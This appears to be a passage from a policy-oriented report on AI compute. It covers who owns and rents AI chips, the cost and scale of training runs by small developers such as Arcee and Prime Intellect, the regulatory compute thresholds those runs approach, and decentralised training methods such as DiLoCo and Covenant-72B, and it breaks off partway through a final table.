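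Chip ownership gives a better idea of how far computing capacity has spread. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how many AI chips the largest companies have acquired. It converts each type into H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

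These five companies' share therefore rose while neocloud revenue was more than tripling each year. The neoclouds were growing from a small base, and the largest companies were buying far more chips. The other 29% also includes chips owned by Chinese companies, some AI developers and many other buyers, so the neoclouds' share must be well below 29%.

CoreWeave's electricity use gives a rough estimate of its share of the world's AI compute. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, and they needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch's power figures cover only the chips, and a whole data centre typically draws about twice as much, which brings the total to about 20 gigawatts. CoreWeave had about 0.85 gigawatts of active power at the time, or roughly 4% of that total. Its share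 of computing power may have been higher, because newer chips do more work per watt.

Small operators can be numerous and still own a very small share of the world's AI chips. If a thousand companies each owned 64 H100s, they would have 64,000 between them, or 0.4% of the world total. A customer could rent a single server from any of these companies, but none of them could supply 25,000 linked chips.

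Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases its estimates on company disclosures and published analysis, and leaves out chips smuggled into China. Epoch mostly counts a chip when its maker records the sale, which can be months before anyone can use it. It also credits a chip to the cloud company that rents it out, even when an AI laboratory is the only user.

### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Gartner (2026), a technology research firm, expects neoclouds to have 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market in 2030, or about $53 billion. Synergy expects their revenue to approach $400 billion in 2031, more than seven times Gartner's figure for the year before.

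The extra year explains only part of the gap. Synergy assumes growth of 58% a year, so its forecast implies about $250 billion in 2030. That is still almost five times Gartner's figure for neoclouds and nearly equal to Gartner's forecast for the whole AI cloud market.

The two firms are probably measuring different things. Gartner defines neoclouds as cloud providers built specifically for AI and other high-performance work, and counts their share of spending on AI cloud services. Synergy also includes platforms for generative AI and data-centre space suitable for dense racks of chips. It describes OpenAI and Anthropic as a separate but related group, but doesn't make clear whether the total includes their sales.

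Under a broad definition of "neocloud", total revenue can count the same computing more than once. Suppose a neocloud rents data-centre space from a landlord and charges a customer for the chips there. If the landlord also counts as a neocloud, the total includes the rent twice, once as the landlord's revenue and again as part of the price the customer pays.

Resale can make estimates of neocloud revenue too low. When Microsoft rents chips from CoreWeave and resells access to its own customers, an analyst who counts only what final customers pay will credit those sales to Microsoft. This could leave up to two thirds of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue out of the neocloud total, or less if Microsoft used some of the chips itself.

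CoreWeave's figures suggest that Gartner's forecast is too low if it is meant to cover all neocloud revenue. CoreWeave expects its revenue to reach an annual rate of $20 billion to $21 billion by the end of 2026, about two fifths of Gartner's figure for all neoclouds four years later. The contracts it had signed by March 2026 would alone bring in about $19 billion a year between April 2028 and March 2030.

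Synergy's forecast has a different weakness. It requires revenue to grow by more than 50% every year for six years, and CoreWeave's accounts show how much borrowing growth that fast needs. It also depends on a few AI laboratories continuing to earn or raise enough money to pay for the chips they have reserved.

### Four parties to one rental

Microsoft passes some of the computing it rents from neoclouds on to its own customers, according to Epoch AI, and Meta rents from both Google and CoreWeave. Synergy says the hyperscalers rent because demand for AI chips has grown faster than they can add capacity. Neoclouds also benefit from having hyperscalers as customers, because lenders are more willing to finance a contract with Microsoft than one with a young AI company.

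If an AI laboratory is the final user, a single set of chips can involve four parties. The table shows what each would typically know and control in such a deal between CoreWeave and Microsoft.

| Party | Example | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | CoreWeave's subsidiary | The contract and the payments | The sale of the chips |
| Operator | CoreWeave | Which machines are in use, and how much power they draw | The power and network connections |
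| Contract holder | Microsoft | Who its customer is and what it pays | Who may use the reserved chips |
| User | An AI laboratory | Which model it is training or running | The work that the chips do |

The owner and the operator belong to the same group here, but if the subsidiary defaulted, its lenders could take over the chips and would need someone to run them. Epoch gives other cases in which a data-centre developer or outside investors share ownership through a joint venture.

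An AI laboratory may rent a neocloud's chips both directly and through another cloud company. Epoch lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers. OpenAI has its own contracts with CoreWeave, and it could also be using CoreWeave's machines through Microsoft. An official adding up OpenAI's computing from suppliers' records would then need to know which of Microsoft's machines were CoreWeave's to avoid counting the same chips twice. If the official asked only CoreWeave, the total would leave out any chips that OpenAI rented through Microsoft.

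The same difficulty arises when a start-up sublets part of its cluster on a marketplace, but it is easier to resolve here because CoreWeave and Microsoft are large, established companies with long contracts and detailed bills. Two requests for records could probably identify the laboratory, though neither company would necessarily know what the laboratory was training.

### Who controls the chips

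These deals spread ownership more widely than control. CoreWeave owns chips that would otherwise have belonged to another company, but it can't rent them to anyone else while Microsoft, OpenAI or Meta has them reserved. Epoch's 71% understates how much computing the five largest companies control, because it leaves out what they rent from neoclouds.

The same figure overstates how much of it they use themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing they use, but they decide what runs on the chips they rent. Because ownership data can't show usage, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents separate estimates of how much computing five leading AI developers use.

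Epoch AI finds that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power, although their share may be rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If both trends continued, OpenAI's share would grow by about a third each year. More neoclouds would not prevent this if they rented most of their chips to the same few laboratories.

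A company that Microsoft or Amazon turns away may be able to rent from a neocloud such as Nebius or Lambda, and a laboratory that rents from several suppliers depends less on any one of them. Some neoclouds also offer what Gartner calls sovereign services, which promise to keep data and operations within one country and protect them from foreign legal claims. Such a promise can't override the law, but it could make it harder for a foreign government to obtain records of who used the chips.

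Almost all of these companies use chips designed by Nvidia. All of CoreWeave's GPUs come from Nvidia, and its contracts with customers require this, so it could not quickly change supplier even if it found a cheaper chip. Nvidia is also one of CoreWeave's customers and shareholders, and it bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January 2026.

Google is the main exception to this dependence on Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, it held about 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022. About three quarters of that, or nearly a fifth of the world total, came from its own chips, called TPUs. Amazon also designs AI chips. Both companies have offered their chips mainly through their own clouds, so customers who want to avoid Nvidia often have to rent from a hyperscaler. This may be starting to change, as Anthropic planned to buy a large number of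 TPUs in 2026.

A government trying to follow chips from the factory would thus need to ask only a few designers, rather than dozens of rental companies. But a designer's sales records may not show where the chips ended up. Epoch notes that Nvidia and other chip companies often record a sale when they deliver chips to a server assembler, which then supplies the company that will run the machines.

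## Small teams that trained large models on rented chips

A few very large customers reserve most of the neoclouds' chips, but small companies also rent clusters of several hundred to a few thousand chips to train language models. Two have published enough detail for outsiders to estimate how much computing they used. Arcee AI trained Trinity Large from scratch on 2,048 B300s. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3 by improving a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had already trained, using 512 H200s for two months.

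Training from scratch begins with pretraining, in which a model starts with random parameters and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then adapts the model to follow instructions, use tools or reason through problems. A team that downloads someone else's pretrained model skips pretraining, which took most of the computing Arcee used.

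### Trinity Large

Arcee has about 30 employees and had raised just under $50 million, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking is the rare powerful U.S.-made*. It began in 2023 by adapting other developers' open models for business customers. In an interview for Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, its founder Mark McQuade says this became difficult because the best open models increasingly came from China, many American customers refused to use them, and Meta had stopped being a reliable American source. In July 2025 Arcee decided to pretrain a large model of its own. It gave up most of its customer work because the same 13 researchers would have had to do both.

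Until then Arcee had managed with 64 H100s. Its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, says it took quite a while to find 2,048 B300s, and that the company planned the rest of the project around the date they would become available. The smaller clusters it used for two trial models were easier to get.

The B300s came through Prime Intellect, a start-up that supplies computing power and writes training software. Sacra's *Prime Intellect* describes the company's business as a marketplace that connects buyers of computing power with suppliers, so the chips may well have belonged to another company. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) credits Prime Intellect with managing the clusters, and seven of the report's named authors work there. A third company, DatologyAI, prepared the training text and lists more than 20 contributors. Arcee's 13 researchers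 could attempt a project of this size partly because Arcee paid for outside expertise as well as chips.

Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most parameters sit in separate groups called experts and a small component called the router chooses which experts handle each token. Most layers of Trinity Large contain 256 experts to choose from. The router picks four, and one further expert handles every token. This greatly reduces the computing needed, which researchers commonly estimate with a simple formula:

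training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

When the model predicts a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six per token. The model has 13 billion active parameters and Arcee used 17 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula leaves out attention, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention would add at most a fifth, judging by the model's dimensions.

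### Failed runs and slow chips

The training run that produced Trinity Large had no spikes in its error rate, according to Sirovatka and colleagues. In the first few attempts, however, the router sent more and more tokens to some experts until others stopped being useful, and the model stopped improving. Atkins recalls that the trouble appeared after about a trillion tokens and that the first ten days were very unstable.

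Developers usually balance the load across experts by nudging the router towards underused experts and away from overused ones by a fixed amount at every step. The team suspected that these fixed nudges kept overshooting, so it replaced them with adjustments that shrink as the load evens out, and averaged them over time to smooth out noise. It also made five other changes, including adding more layers without experts and switching from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. The run became stable, but the team had no time to test which changes were responsible.

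The team also had trouble with the hardware. B300s were new, and some software did not fully support them. Chips failed intermittently until new firmware arrived, and the data centre took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. The team kept spare servers ready and set an alarm to sound if three minutes passed without a completed training step. Based on the report's batch sizes, the full run took about 139,000 steps, or one every 20 seconds.

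According to notes by Lockwood, pretraining lasted 33 days, which comes to 1.6 million GPU-hours. VentureBeat reports that the B300 is twice as fast as the previous generation. At that speed and 40% utilisation, the cluster would have performed about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.5 times the estimate based on the model's size. Actual utilisation was therefore probably between 11% and 14%, though it would be higher if the 33 days included the ten unstable ones. Switching to 16-bit arithmetic slowed the chips, and Atkins says the team knew it was not using them to their full capacity.

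### How good the model was

The pretrained version of Trinity Large scored about as well as the pretrained version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5, an open model from July 2025 that Arcee had chosen as its target at the start. Atkins points out that a team starting a six-month project cannot know what rivals will have released by the end, so it has to aim at a model that already exists.

Arcee had spent most of its cluster time on pretraining, so the version it released in January 2026 was only lightly post-trained. It scored 63% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 24% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Arcee was already training a version to reason at length, and Atkins reported scores of about 75% and the mid-80s for it on the same tests. Arcee released that version, Trinity-Large-Thinking, in April. The Decoder reports that on tests of agents it kept up with Claude Opus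 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, but that it lagged behind in general reasoning.

The team raised the model's AIME score from 24% to the mid-80s without repeating the pretraining. Atkins mentions 230 billion tokens of worked examples for post-training, which by the same formula would take 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1.4% of the pretraining total. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers, added an unknown amount of compute. Part of the gain also comes from letting the model write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which increases the compute needed for each answer.

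### INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect put nearly all its effort into post-training. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, a report with 22 authors, started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained model that Z.ai had released for anyone to download. It has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. The team trained it in three stages:

1. It trained the model on about 217 billion tokens of worked examples in mathematics, code, science and conversation. Much of this text came from public collections of answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.
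2. A second round of examples taught the model to use tools and keep track of long tasks.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted problems with answers that software could check, such as programs that had to pass a set of tests.

During reinforcement learning, 44 servers generated answers while 16 others used those answers to update the model. Each step covered 4,096 answers and took about 25 minutes. The 44 servers kept generating with slightly outdated parameters instead of waiting for the other 16 to finish, and they loaded new parameters in the middle of an answer. Without this, each step took more than twice as long.

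The first stage used about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute for the other two is harder to estimate because it depends on how long the answers were and how many steps the team ran. A plausible total for all three stages is between 2 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Trinity Large needed.

The team had its 512 H200s for two months, or about 740,000 GPU-hours, which included many experiments. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, the price of a one-year H100 contract in March 2026, that would cost $1.7 million, though H200s usually cost somewhat more. Prime Intellect acted as its own cloud provider, setting up and running the cluster itself, but it may have rented the machines from another owner.

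INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same model on all six tests the team reported. The table shows the percentage scores of both versions and of two larger open models of the time.

| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-4.6 | DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.0 | 82.0 | 90.3 | 84.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.3 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 71.6 |
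| GPQA Diamond (science) | 74.4 | 73.3 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 84.6 |

Prime Intellect says the model outperforms many larger frontier models. That holds for mathematics, but GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek v3.2 were ahead on the other three tests in the table. The comparison also omits the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Prime Intellect ran most of the tests itself and published the code so others could repeat them.

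Adapting an existing model is common among small developers. Arcee AI complained in *The Trinity Manifesto* that most American work on open models consisted of "polishing other people's checkpoints" (saved copies of trained models). SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) reports that developers often customise an open model instead of training one from scratch. Prime Intellect sells a service for this. By October 2026, customers could use it to retrain all of a model's parameters on machines that the company manages, paying by the GPU-hour.

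### From FLOP to dollars

The rent for a training run depends on the amount of computing, the speed of the chips and the hourly price:

rent = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation) × price per GPU-hour

The table again assumes each H100 runs at 40% utilisation, or about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, and uses the March 2026 contract price of $2.35. The last column shows how many chips are needed to finish in 90 days.

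| Training compute | GPU-hours | Rent | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | $165,000 | 33 |
| 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP (Trinity Large) | 930,000 | $2.2 million | 430 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $16.5 million | 3,250 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | $165 million | 32,500 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 350 million | $825 million | 163,000 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. By these estimates, Grok 4 took almost 400 times as much computing as Trinity Large. A start-up with $50 million could in theory rent enough chips for 10^25 FLOP, but 10^26 would cost more than three times all the money Arcee had raised.

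Rents change with the market, and at the October 2025 low of about $1.70 an hour, 10^25 FLOP would have cost $12 million. The customer would also have to find the chips, and in early 2026 even 64 linked H100s were hard to get, let alone 3,250.

Utilisation can change the result even more. If H100s ran at the 11% utilisation that Trinity Large seems to have achieved, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $60 million. A very small project shows a similar gap between expected and actual cost. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a model with 340 million active parameters that a few volunteers trained on 5.4 billion tokens. The formula gives 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, which should cost less than $20 on H100s, but the volunteers spent $180 to $260.

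Rent for the final run is also only part of what a developer spends. In a post quoted by Interconnects, Arcee says its whole effort cost $20 million, about nine times the table's figure for Trinity Large. That includes computing, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. VentureBeat attributes all $20 million to the 33-day run, but Arcee's account is more likely to be right, and rental prices support it. B300s rented for about $4.55 an hour in late 2025. At that price, the run's 1.6 million GPU-hours would have cost $7.4 million, and Arcee may have paid less under contract.

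The two trial models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, account for some of the remainder. Arcee trained Nano for a little over 30 days and Mini for about 45, on up to 512 H200s each. At $2 to $3 an hour per chip, the two runs together cost $2 million to $3 million at most. That leaves about half of the $20 million for abandoned runs, post-training, data and staff. A larger run would not raise all of these costs in proportion. Thirteen researchers earn the same wages whether they train on 5 trillion tokens or 50 trillion, but a failed run on a larger cluster wastes much more money.

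McQuade says Arcee committed 65% to 70% of its capital to the models, but $20 million is 40% of $50 million. He may have been counting only the money the company still had. Either way, Arcee could not have afforded many more failures, whereas a large laboratory can absorb a failed run of this size.

### Which legal duties apply

Only two of Arcee's three Trinity models are above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Nano used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, Mini used 1.8 × 10^23, and Trinity Large used 13 times the threshold. If Arcee offers the two larger models in the EU, it has the duties of a general-purpose provider. The AI Act waives the technical documentation for models whose weights are published under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose systemic risk, so their developers mainly need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

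Trinity Large used about an eighth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk. At the pace of the 33-day run, the same cluster would have needed about eight months to reach that threshold, or ten weeks at 40% utilisation. A team of Arcee's size could become subject to the Act's heavier duties without renting a bigger cluster, if it improved its software and could pay for the extra weeks. Thirteen researchers would have trouble meeting those duties alongside their other work.

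The thresholds in California and New York are much higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Arcee's cluster would have taken almost seven years to reach that at the pace of the Trinity run. A small company that did reach it would be exempt from the heaviest duties because of its low revenue. In California, it would still have to publish basic information about the model on release and report critical safety incidents to the state.

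INTELLECT-3 is a modified version of GLM-4.5-Air-Base, so whether Prime Intellect counts as its provider depends on the Commission's one-third test. If Z.ai trained the original on as many tokens as Arcee used, the training took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Prime Intellect probably used well under a third of that, or 4 × 10^23 FLOP. INTELLECT-3 still beat Z.ai's own version on every benchmark Prime Intellect reported, so a modification's share of compute is a poor measure of how much it improves a model.

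### The developer has to do the counting

No official system measures the FLOP used in a training run, so a developer that might exceed 10^25 has to calculate its own total. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. Developers normally decide the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so they can often tell months ahead that a model will cross the threshold.

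Pretraining compute is easy to calculate from these two numbers, but deciding what else belongs in the total is harder. The Act's recitals, its explanatory text, include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

Synthetic data could matter for Trinity Large's compute total, because DatologyAI used AI models to generate more than 8 trillion tokens of text for it. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training a model of the same size on it. If DatologyAI's models had 13 billion active parameters, generating the text took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would raise Trinity Large's total by 16%. The true figure depends on the size of DatologyAI's models, which DatologyAI knows better than Arcee does.

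It is also unclear whether abandoned runs count as part of the final model's "training". Each of Arcee's failed attempts used perhaps 8 × 10^22 FLOP if it broke down after a trillion tokens. The team threw away the resulting parameters but kept what it had learned about stabilising the run. Counting such attempts makes little difference to Arcee, but it could put a developer that is just below a threshold over it.

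A cloud provider can check a developer's compute total only roughly, because it has to guess the chips' utilisation. A guess of 40% would give 3.5 times the likely figure for Trinity Large. For INTELLECT-3, it would give 10^24 FLOP, at least ten times too much, because the rental included experiments and most of the chips were generating answers during the last stage. Rental records alone would give an official an upper limit on each customer's compute, but the official would need the developer's own records to learn how much went into one model.

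### When one model has several landlords

A rental record also covers only one provider's chips, and developers have ordinary reasons to use several providers. Arcee pretrained Mini and Nano on its 512-chip cluster, then moved them to the 64 H100s it normally used for post-training. Atkins says the move caused technical problems, so the company used the B300s for all its work on the January version of Trinity Large. Arcee may have used a second cluster again for Trinity-Large-Thinking. *Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking is a 399B open MoE* (2026), a post on the technology blog devtake, reports that Arcee post-trained the model on 1,152 H100s.

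If two companies own the two clusters, each has accurate bills for its own part but cannot see the total. The second may not know how much computing had already gone into the model when the model arrived. The work of a data supplier such as DatologyAI would appear in the accounts of yet another provider, under the supplier's name. Only Arcee deals with all of them, so only Arcee could add up the total without asking the others for confidential records.

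Reinforcement learning makes it easier to divide the work. In Prime Intellect's system, each server that writes answers runs independently and needs only the problems and an occasional copy of the updated parameters. Senghaas and colleagues note that these servers can be in several clusters. Intel Capital, which has invested in Prime Intellect and so has reason to present its work favourably, describes running reinforcement learning on idle computing power gathered from data centres around the world. The technical report describes a design that would allow this.

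Arcee's supplier, Prime Intellect, knew far more about the training run than a bare-metal provider normally would. Its staff helped write the technical report, so it knew the model's size, the number of tokens and how the run went, and could have estimated the training compute as accurately as Arcee. It learned this by working on the model. A customer that rented the same 2,048 chips without asking for help would not have had to share any of this information.

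The volunteers who trained the $200 model solved the same problem by publishing a shared ledger of who had trained what. Each volunteer trained the model on one rented GPU before handing it to the next person. Anyone can use the ledger to add up the contributions, provided each volunteer reported honestly.

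## Training one model on chips owned by many operators

The volunteers who trained the $200 model took turns, so only one chip worked on it at any time. A large model would take centuries that way. Chips from many owners would have to train it at the same time and combine their results, but ordinary training sends far more data between chips than an internet connection can carry.

### Why training usually happens at one site

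In ordinary training, groups of chips exchange sets of corrections to the model, called gradients, at every step. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies of the model stay identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating one another several times a second, but on slower runs, such as Trinity Large, a step takes about 20 seconds.

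A gradient has one number for every parameter, so larger models need larger exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a model with 671 billion parameters over home connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take eight days, and the run would need about 235,000 of them, so it would take about 5,000 years.

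Every group also has to wait for the slowest one. *Agora*, a July 2026 paper on pretraining over the internet (unrelated to the pricing paper of the same name), cites Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Faulty chips or memory caused most of them. Meta had spare servers and software to restart the job. Machines that belong to many owners are less predictable, because their speeds differ and an owner can withdraw one at any time.

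### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed letting each site train alone for long periods. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication. The method repeats these steps:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Site *i* trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. It uses an ordinary training algorithm, called the inner optimiser, and ends with parameters θᵢ.
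3. The site calculates its overall change, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The sites exchange their changes and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k, where k is the number of sites.
5. An outer optimiser applies the average change to the shared parameters. In its simplest form, the new θ is θ − αΔ, where α controls the size of the update.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the new θ and begins again.

DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, meaning it carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked better than the same optimiser without momentum.

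Exchanging changes less often reduces traffic, but the copies drift further apart before the sites average them. In the main experiment, eight sites trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged changes every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary training with the same data and computing. Ordinary training reached 14.72 with eight times as many steps on smaller batches, but took eight times as long. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. The largest model tested had only 400 million parameters, so the experiments could not show whether the method would work for a large one.

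### The saving for a 10-billion-parameter model

Suppose several sites train a model with 10 billion parameters over connections of one gigabit a second. With ordinary training and four bytes per number, each site has to send 40 gigabytes at every step, which takes 320 seconds. A server with eight H100s computes each step in about 23 seconds, so it would spend only about 7% of its time computing.

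With DiLoCo, the sites can exchange changes every 100 steps and round each number to one byte. This cuts the data they send by a factor of 400, to 10 gigabytes per 100 steps, or 0.1 gigabytes a step on average. Each exchange takes 80 seconds and follows 38 minutes of training, so the chips compute about 97% of the time.

Real exchanges are slower. The sites usually pass data around a ring, first to add up the changes and then to distribute the result, so each site sends nearly twice as much data as this example assumes. The slowest connection in the ring also slows the whole exchange.

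### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect, which later supplied Arcee's B300s, used these settings to train INTELLECT-1 in late 2024. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens over 42 days. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) credits 30 companies and individuals with providing the computing. Up to 14 servers with eight H100s each took part at once, across three continents.

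When all the servers were in the United States, an exchange typically took 103 seconds and the chips spent 96% of the time computing. When servers in Europe and Asia were included, an exchange took 469 seconds and computing time fell to 83%. Connections sometimes slowed for no apparent reason, so the software kept measuring them and rearranged the ring to avoid the slowest ones. Training usually continued when servers left, but when four of 12 dropped out together, it became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

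The INTELLECT-1 run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or some 42,000 H100-hours. At the March 2026 contract price, one customer could have rented that much computing from one seller for about $100,000. The run therefore tested the method, but its contributors didn't need to pool chips to get that much computing.

Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-13B was trained at one site on as many tokens as INTELLECT-1, using about 30% more compute. It scored 46.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5%. INTELLECT-1 narrowly beat the smaller LLaMA-7B on MMLU but did worse on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. The models were trained on different text, so DiLoCo may not explain the differences.

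### INTELLECT-2

In 2025, before INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect spread reinforcement learning across many owners' machines to improve QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company updated the model on a cluster it trusted and let outside contributors generate answers to mathematics and programming problems. Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing machines. Some could use consumer graphics cards, because generating answers takes less memory than training.

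After each update, relay servers sent the new parameters (62 gigabytes) to the contributors, which took 14 minutes on average. Meanwhile, contributors kept generating answers with parameters two or more steps old. In earlier tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using parameters up to four steps old had not slowed learning.

Contributors had an incentive to cut corners, for example by running a smaller model or choosing easy problems, so the software assigned the problems and required a compact record of the model's internal calculations with every answer. Trusted machines recalculated the records for a random sample of answers and removed contributors whose records didn't match. Recalculating a record was up to 100 times faster than generating the answer.

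The outside machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the central cluster. The report gives no total, but the length of the experiments and the number of answers per step suggest a total on the order of 10^22 FLOP. The model got better at the training problems, and Prime Intellect says it improved on QwQ-32B. The team also wanted to teach the model to keep its answers to a requested length, but the runs were too short for that.

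### Covenant-72B

Prime Intellect coordinated both INTELLECT runs, and INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved contributors. Covenant-72B let anyone with a suitable server take part in pretraining. In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues described it in *Covenant-72B* as the largest collaborative run over the internet. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the formula used for Trinity Large, its training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1.

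Each participant needed at least eight B200s, so the network was made up of data-centre servers rather than home computers. After every 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, each participant sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the block. A block therefore took 896 bits, 146 times less than the 131,072 bits needed to send every change at four bytes each. Participants saved most of what they had not sent and added it to the next round's changes, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

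Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took 70 seconds a round, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with their assumed download speed of 500 megabits a second. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, and in a full round each participant downloads 19 of them. Those downloads would take ten minutes at 500 megabits a second, and the chips would compute for only two thirds of the time. Finishing in 70 seconds requires more than 4 gigabits a second, a speed available in data centres but not in most homes.

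Because strangers could join, the project needed a way to reject useless or dishonest work. A program called a validator tested participants' changes on small samples of text and measured whether the model's predictions improved. It penalised anyone whose changes helped more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, a sign of copying. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes each round, and the run used changes from 16.9 of them. The 94.5% figure doesn't account for the nearly one-third of submissions that went unused.

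The table compares the pretrained model with two that other developers trained at single sites.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

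Covenant-72B performed about as well as both models with less compute, although their training data differed. This is good evidence that the method works at this size. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models perform better. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 40.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test. INTELLECT-3 scored 81.9%, partly because it reasoned at length before answering.

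### How far behind the largest runs

Covenant-72B used about a third as much compute as Trinity Large. The gap to the largest developers is much wider.

| Model | Where it trained | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 servers on three continents | 6 × 10^22 | 8,300 times as much |
| Covenant-72B | About 17 servers at a time | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 times as much |
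| Trinity Large | 2,048 rented B300s | 1.3 × 10^24 | 385 times as much |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,000 H100s | 3.6 × 10^25 | 14 times as much |
| Grok 4 | xAI's own chips | 5 × 10^26 | – |

The figure for Llama 3 comes from applying the usual formula to its 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralised training, gives both of these numbers and the number of chips.

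Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. At those rates, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Growth was slower between the two best-documented pretraining runs, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. It was eightfold over the 16 months from the end of INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B's report, or a little under fivefold a year. At that rate, decentralised runs would not gain on the largest ones. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason to doubt that the early growth, which started from very small projects, will last.

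### Does quality hold up as more sites join?

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested how DiLoCo's results change with model size and the number of copies trained in parallel. They compared its loss, the average error in predicting text, with that of ordinary training after both methods had used the same number of tokens. The copies exchanged changes every 30 steps.

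| Model size | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

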